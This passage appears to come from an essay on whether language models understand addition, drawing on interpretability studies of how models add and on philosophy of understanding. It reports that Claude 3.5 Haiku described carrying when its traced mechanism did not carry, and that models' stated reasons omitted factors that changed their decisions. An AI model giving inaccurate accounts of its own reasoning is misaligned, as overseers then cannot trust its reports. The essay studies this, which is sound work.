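The best-known trace of a single sum comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes a method that replaces some of a model's parts with ones that are easier to interpret, then graphs how the parts influence one another on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it adds 36 and 59.

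The model used two separate paths at the same time. One estimated roughly how big the answer was, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 from the ones column to the tens column, because a good enough estimate already includes it.

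When the researchers asked the same model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests in a summary of the research that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do it without such a guide.

That reading is plausible because most written explanations of 36 + 59 mention carrying, so a model trained to predict text will tend to mention it too, whatever happened inside. Carrying is a valid way to do the sum, but the trace doesn't show the model doing it. Although the trace describes a replacement that only approximates the original model, the mismatch is large enough that asking a model how it adds is not a good way to settle the question.

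People can't report everything their brains do either, and Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details. But a child who has just carried a 1 on paper can accurately say so. A language model that writes out the columns before it answers can similarly refer back to what it wrote. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no written working to refer to when it explained its sum.

### Six months after August

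Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. They were testing whether the model instead moves halfway round a circle, a method that seemed possible because earlier research had found that language models' activations for the months lie in a circle.

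Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions about months into ordinary sums. In more than 60 per cent of cases the model then gave the number they had predicted, such as 14 for the August question, or that number plus 100. It never answered with a month. Copying also worked in the other direction. Activations from 6 + 8 made the model answer "February". For months, weekdays and hours, the model used the dials that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers and not calendars. The researchers traced the adding to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons.

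This also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. It answered 82 per cent of the questions about months correctly when the gap was a year or less, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the year. When the activations from questions it got wrong were copied into a sum, they still produced the correct total 63 per cent of the time. The model had often found the right total, such as 30 for the month twenty months after October, but failed to convert it into the right month, June.

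This result is a reason for caution in interpreting the modular addition experiments. Nanda and colleagues' network had only one task, addition modulo 113, so a circle with 113 positions suited it perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle but also has a general method of addition, and it uses the general method to add months.

### Carries that are nearly there

A carry wire in the adder settles at one of two voltages. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that carries are less definite in Qwen3-4B. The model writes its answers one digit at a time from the left, so it has to allow for carries from columns it hasn't reached yet. Wen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and most of its mistakes were digits that were off by one.

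Wen and colleagues explain these mistakes by a quantity they call the carry potential. A column's carry potential is the total of everything to its right in all three numbers, expressed as a fraction of one unit in that column. The whole-number part is the true carry. A potential of 1.51 means a carry of 1 and is about halfway between whole numbers, whereas 0.98 means a carry of 0 but is close to 1. They propose that the model estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds it down. If so, mistakes should be common near whole numbers and rare halfway between them, which is what they found.

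One of the paper's examples, with even longer numbers, shows how this goes wrong. The correct total was 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, about 0.9 of a carry into the millions column. The model wrote a 9 in that column instead of an 8, as if the carry had been a full 1.

The estimated error grew from 0.05 of a carry with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. Wen and colleagues also tried to correct the answers by using probes to read the column sum and the carry from the model's activations. In one comparison, this got 86.7 per cent of digits right. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised that to 96.0 per cent, while replacing the column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5 per cent. So the model adds up columns fairly well and usually fails on the carry.

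### Does the shape belong to the sum?

When the activations for a quantity form a neat shape, the shape may belong to something else. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, using the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. For each quantity in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as a digit or a carry, they checked whether a probe can find it, what shape its activations make, whether the shape survives when they remove the activations for related quantities, and whether the model's output depends on the quantity.

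The first test was easy to pass, but the third was hard. Kumar and colleagues reached a conclusion on the third test in 1,330 cases, each a combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the data. In 81 per cent of these cases, the shape was inherited from a related quantity. The answer's digits and the carries never had a shape of their own. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

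The shapes support the earlier work better than these numbers suggest. Where the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was always either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes as the numbers grow, or a torus, which combines two circles. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the helix. Whether they count a shape as inherited depends on the list of related quantities they drew up in advance, and they looked only at the last token of the prompt. Their results still undermine any argument that a model computes the carry simply because a probe finds it.

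Removing the directions that a shape occupied lowered accuracy on addition by an average of 15.0 points in GPT-J but by only 2.0 in Llama. That agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that the helix matters less in Llama.

### Where the accounts still conflict

Some of the disagreements come from which neurons researchers count. Baeumel and colleagues count neurons whose activity varies with the digits in a column, and they assign about 60 per cent of the neurons in each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B to one of the digit groups. Feucht and colleagues count the neurons that build the sum, and need only 28 in a closely related model. Kantamneni and Tegmark are in between, finding that 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons are enough to answer 80 per cent of prompts.

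Other conflicting results are harder to reconcile. Wen and colleagues found that 9 and 0 are far apart in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, as they would be on a line, rather than adjacent, as they would be on a dial that repeats every ten. The conflict may reflect a difference between layers, since the last layer determines which digit the model writes. It may also come from how models split numbers into tokens. Qwen3-4B handles each digit as a separate token, whereas Llama 3 reads 347 as one token and can produce 578 in one step, so an algorithm that works for one may not be available to the other.

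Accuracy varies with the prompt as well as the model. In tests by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who added instructions to the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of two-number sums right. It got only 55.9 per cent right in tests by Mamidanna and colleagues, who used nearly the same range of numbers. In 2025 Yan tested four models on sums of numbers with one to six digits, and their accuracy ranged from 60.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 97.3 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

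All of these failures, including those reported in 2026, come from models with four to eight billion weights that had to answer without written working. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and they can write out a long sum step by step or run a program to do it. None of these papers measures how well the leading models add, so we can't infer from the error rates what those models get wrong. We also don't know whether they use helices, digit groups or something nobody has looked for yet.

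## Can a learned adding circuit understand if a wired one does not?

Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example of a machine that has grasped a principle is the network that adds modulo 113 by the dial method. If they are right, it is hard to say whether the four-bit adder understands addition too. It is also small, general and correct, but hardly anyone credits it with understanding.

### Three kinds of understanding

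For Beckmann and Queloz, understanding is seeing connections, and a network can make three kinds of connection.

Conceptual understanding, as they call it, connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached full strength only for the bridge. When they forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

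A system has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects concepts into facts and tracks those facts as they change. Othello-GPT is a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, where a single move can flip many discs. They could still read the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When they changed the activations to flip or remove a disc, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

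The highest kind of understanding, principled understanding, connects many facts through a rule. The example is the network that switched from memorised sums to the dials. Beckmann and Queloz write that its circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding" in recent philosophy. Those conditions follow, with the wired adder included for comparison.

| Condition | Network that adds modulo 113 | Four-bit adder |
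|---|---|---|
| Contains explanatory connections | Formulas for adding angles | Carries between columns |
| Relies on truths | Trigonometry | Place value |
| Unites many facts | 12,769 sums | 256 sums |
| Compresses them | One circuit replaces stored answers | Twenty gates do the work of 256 rows |
| Handles new cases | Sums held back from training | Sums nobody has tried |
| Has wide scope and consistent use | Yes | Yes |
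| Reflects a pursuit of simplicity | Through weight decay | Only the engineer's |

The last condition is the only one the adder might fail. In some ways it does better than the network, because its gates compute an exact answer without adding up the scores of five dials, and an engineer can extend it by attaching another stage.

Both devices meet the condition about new cases too easily. For Beckmann and Queloz, a network that answers unseen sums correctly has the ability to draw inferences that philosophers such as Hills associate with grasping. But Hills also requires people to reason about similar cases with different details. A network trained to add modulo 113 can't add hours on a clock face, and it has no way to take the question as input.

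One could accept that the adder has principled understanding too, as Dennett might in his "sorta" sense. Every pocket calculator would then have the highest of the three kinds of understanding but neither of the other two. Anyone who finds that absurd has to name something the network has and the adder lacks.

### Does it matter that the network learned?

The network learned its method without being told about dials, whereas an engineer designed every connection in the adder. But suppose someone copies the trained network's weights into a blank one. The copy has learned nothing, yet it computes the same cosines and gives the same scores for every sum. If the original understands modular addition, it is hard to deny that the copy does too. The learning therefore explains only where the original's understanding came from, if it has any. A child who works out carrying alone may impress us more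 than one who is taught it, but both can understand it equally well.

The network also differs from the adder in having replaced memorised cases with a general method, since the adder never memorised anything. This change gave researchers useful evidence that the network had stopped relying on stored answers. But with enough training sums, networks of this kind reached the general method without a delay, and it would be strange to say that they understood less because they spent less time memorising.

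Being able to learn more is different, because it is an ability a system has now. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses "knowing" for having a fixed method that covers a whole domain, and "understanding" for building and changing such methods. By that standard the finished network doesn't understand addition either, because its weights stopped changing when training ended, and until then a separate program was changing them. Beckmann and Queloz say such a network has "crystallized" understanding, as opposed to "fluid" understanding, which is the ability to find a new principle when a new problem requires one.

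### Another stage, or the same stage again?

Choi also discusses wired adders, and concludes that they compute sums without knowing addition. The argument uses a measure called intelligence density:

intelligence density = log N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, and C is the length of its description. A system knows a domain if N grows without limit as the domain grows while C stays fixed. An adder for two n-bit numbers has 2²ⁿ possible input pairs. Choi uses this count for N, so log₂ N is 2n. If we use the number of gates, 5n, as a rough stand-in for C, the density (log₂ N divided by C) is 0.4 for both a 4-bit and a 64-bit adder. A written method for addition uses the same carry rule for every column, so C stays fixed and the density keeps rising as the numbers get longer.

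This standard doesn't favour the learned circuit. The network accepts only 113 possible values for each number and would need new weights for a larger modulus.

The verdict that an adder does not know addition is also easy to overturn. The instruction "Build 64 copies of this full adder and connect the carries" is hardly longer than the one for four copies. If C is the length of a description rather than the amount of hardware, it barely grows, and adders do know addition after all. An engineer could even add numbers of any length with a single five-gate full adder, by passing the columns through it one at a time and storing the carry in a one-bit memory. Few people would say that adding this memory gave the circuit the knowledge it had lacked.

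### What the states are for

Training may also give a network's internal states a function. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a kind of selection, because it keeps the states that help produce correct outputs. If a state has the function of representing the bridge, a response to something else is an error, whatever the network's users think.

The states of a wired adder have functions too, but those functions come from the engineer's intentions rather than from training. This difference could bear on understanding, because training offers a way for symbols to mean something without anyone assigning the meaning. People still chose the sums that the network trained on and decided which answers were right, but this objection is not decisive, since teachers do the same for children.

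The greater difficulty is that the training sums don't determine which number each state represents. Suppose we read each of the network's number labels as standing for twice its usual number, modulo 113. Then 55 becomes 110, 71 becomes 29, and their sum, 13, becomes 26. The result is still correct, because 110 + 29 = 139, and 139 − 113 = 26. Every other sum in the training set also stays correct, and the same is true for any whole-number multiplier from 1 to 112. Training relates the network's states to one another through addition, but it doesn't make any of them stand for 13 in particular. Learning therefore doesn't remove the problem that arose when people swapped the labels on the adder's voltages.

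### What surrounds the circuit

A language model has more evidence of what numbers mean. In its training text, "twelve" appears with months and eggs as well as with sums, and interpreting every number as its double would contradict the calendar. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same few neurons to add months as to add numbers. Such connections matter to understanding if understanding is seeing how things fit together. But they don't distinguish the modulo 113 network from the adder, because neither has any concept to connect with its numbers.

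The ability to explain addition and correct mistakes in it divides the devices in the same way. A language model can explain why the small 1 goes to the left or find the mistake in a pupil's worksheet, but the wired adder and the small network can do neither. These abilities are much closer than a device's history to what Hills and most teachers mean by understanding.

Understanding addition doesn't require a learned adding circuit. When a language model runs a program to do a long sum, wired adders in a processor do the adding. If the model understands addition, its understanding doesn't depend on whether the circuit that produced the total was learned or wired, just as an accountant's understanding doesn't depend on who designed her calculator.

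Arguing from circuits is awkward because the modulo 113 network, whose method is best understood, has none of the connections. Researchers still disagree about how language models add, though these models do have the connections.

### Good methods among shortcuts

A large model that has a good method may still not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from word-for-word recall to general rules, that run in parallel without much central control. In one study, researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can outweigh it. The model is therefore more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and edible fruits than one with the same form that calls apples "vegetations" and vegetations "institutions". Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT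 seems to stop relying on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then enough.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too. They think the difference is that people can override a shortcut and look for fewer principles that explain more. They conclude that a model's success on many tasks gives less reason for trust than similar success by a person, because it doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

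That is a good reason to be careful about trusting the machine, but a weaker reason to deny that it understands addition. A child can understand addition even if she recalls 8 + 7 from memory and works out only harder sums, such as 48 + 37. The wired adder, which always uses the same sound method, shows that having no shortcuts isn't enough for understanding.

### "It only predicts the next word"

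Saying that a language model is only matrix multiplication doesn't settle the question, though many people think it does. This is the argument from mechanism with multiplications in place of gates, and it depends on the same faulty step from the parts to the whole. It is also inaccurate, because the model contains other kinds of operations too. Without them, its series of matrix multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, which can't multiply two of its inputs together, as the dial method has to do with cosines and sines.

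The claim that a model only predicts the next word describes the model's task rather than one of its parts. The adder and the lookup table showed that the same task can be done by different methods, and a model that correctly predicts what follows "36 + 59 =" needs some method of finding the sum.

A more specific version is that language models predict by tracking which words tended to follow which in the training text. Researchers can test this because it is a claim about the algorithm. In one experiment with Othello-GPT, they excluded all games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of the possible games, from the training data. The network still chose legal moves in those games. The modulo 113 network likewise gave correct answers to thousands of sums that were not in its training data. Both results rule out counting sequences from the training data as the explanation,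 but neither shows that the networks understood what they were doing.

### Definitions without use

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, because text contains only the form of language. Sahlgren and Carlsson replied in *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) that critics of language models were treating understanding as a single thing. They held that there are several kinds, and that a grasp of the structure of language could be a genuine kind. Their reply is especially plausible for arithmetic, because much of what there is to know about a number is how it relates to other numbers.

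A more recent argument relies on what models do. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why an exam with a few dozen questions can show that a person understands a subject. Their answer is that people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every relevant example into right or wrong, and let f be some person's interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which the following holds:

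if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

This has to be true only of interpretations that people actually have. A language model might have a different one that matches f* on the whole exam but differs from it elsewhere, much as quus matches plus up to a limit. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out", and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

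The table gives each model's error rate on concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues report double the rates shown here, so that random guessing would score 1.

| Model | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |

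All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these error rates are no guide to the leading models of late 2026. Even then, the models differed greatly in consistency. When the researchers showed GPT-4o its own examples, it contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for o3-mini.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they say no one who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how people scored on the same tasks. Some children give answers that seem impossible to reconcile. Auburn accepted one answer for cookies and another for the worksheet, and Benny passed his tests with wrong rules.

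The argument about exams still holds despite these objections, because it doesn't depend on the error rates. A child's clear explanation of carrying is good evidence that she can recognise a carry in a new setting, since children rarely have one ability without the other. A language model was trained on thousands of explanations of carrying, so its explanation is weaker evidence of the same ability. The remedy is to test that ability directly, with unfamiliar number bases or deliberately faulty sums.

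### Why 95, and how?

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but Anthropic's trace didn't show it doing so. Choi would not count this against the model. People who ask why someone gave an answer usually want reasons that support it, and a person who gives such reasons isn't describing what their neurons did either. In Choi's terms, people and language models both explain at the level of content, and neither can observe the mechanism that produces their answers.

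This defence works if someone asks why 36 + 59 is 95, because an account of carrying is a correct and complete reply. But the same account is wrong if someone asks how the model got 95. That person wants to know the steps, which lie between the reasons for the answer and the physical mechanism of neurons or weights. People can often report the steps they used.

A wrong report about the steps doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding. A boy might add on his fingers and then, to please his teacher, say that he carried. His explanation of carrying may be sound even though he didn't carry. But since the explanation played no part in producing his answer, it gives us no reason to expect that he could use it to find a mistake in his finger counting.

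*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) provides some evidence about newer models, though it studies decisions rather than sums. When models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 justified a decision by its expected value, and researchers then changed the case, the decision flipped in the predicted direction 59 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The stated reasons therefore had some connection with the decisions, but the models did not mention other factors that substantially changed what they decided.

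### A disproof instead of a sum

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a row give 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid gives 180. Erdős found a denser grid that gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

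Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so allow many more differences of length one. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these systems well but hadn't expected them to matter for points in a plane. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not built it for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called the result the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

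A proof like this is evidence of understanding that no number of correct sums can provide. A skeptic can always say that an adder's engineer did the understanding. Here no engineer knew the answer, and most experts believed the opposite. The model couldn't have looked up the proof, and it had no known procedure to follow, as there is for carrying. Unlike a sum, a proof also gives reasons, which other mathematicians could check line by line. The model connected two distant fields after its training had ended, which is what Beckmann and Queloz mean by fluid understanding. They thought language models were generally weak at that, and this result is strong evidence that at least one no longer is.

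Researchers traced the dials, but nobody has traced how the model found the proof. The result won't persuade Searle's followers, who think a program could do all of this without understanding anything. But they can no longer support that view by pointing to something simple that the machine fails to do.

### What the medallists meant by a proxy

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement against AI companies' use of open problems as benchmarks. It came about a week after what Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes as the fall of one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hong (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that OpenAI's solution took 88 hours and that thousands of AI agents exchanged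 2.7 million messages. Whether the agents as a group understood something that no single agent did is a practical question, whereas Dneprov's stadium of students in 1961 was imaginary.

The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. Cornelißen (2026), in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, quotes their objection that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because anyone who solved one had usually found a new method. Much as in the argument about exams, a solution was good evidence of new understanding as long as people could rarely get one without it.

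The medallists are concerned mainly with mathematicians' understanding, so their statement isn't an argument that AI understands nothing. Their statement does apply to some people who use AI. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Jeong (2026), also of iNews24, that more and more papers come from authors outside mathematics who got a counterexample from a language model without understanding the subject. They are like Rapaport's button-presser, who gets correct sums from a calculator without having learned to add.

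Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objections to seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was thousands of pages long, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb, and groups of people may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

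There is already some evidence that people learned something from the unit distance proof. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote a companion paper to it, asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, and OpenAI quotes his answer as "a moderated yes". He thinks number theory has much more to offer such questions than anyone had suspected. But people can also learn from a map, so this doesn't show that the model understands its proof. To test that, mathematicians could ask it why the Gaussian integers fall short, have it adapt the argument to another distance, or give it a version with a subtle mistake.
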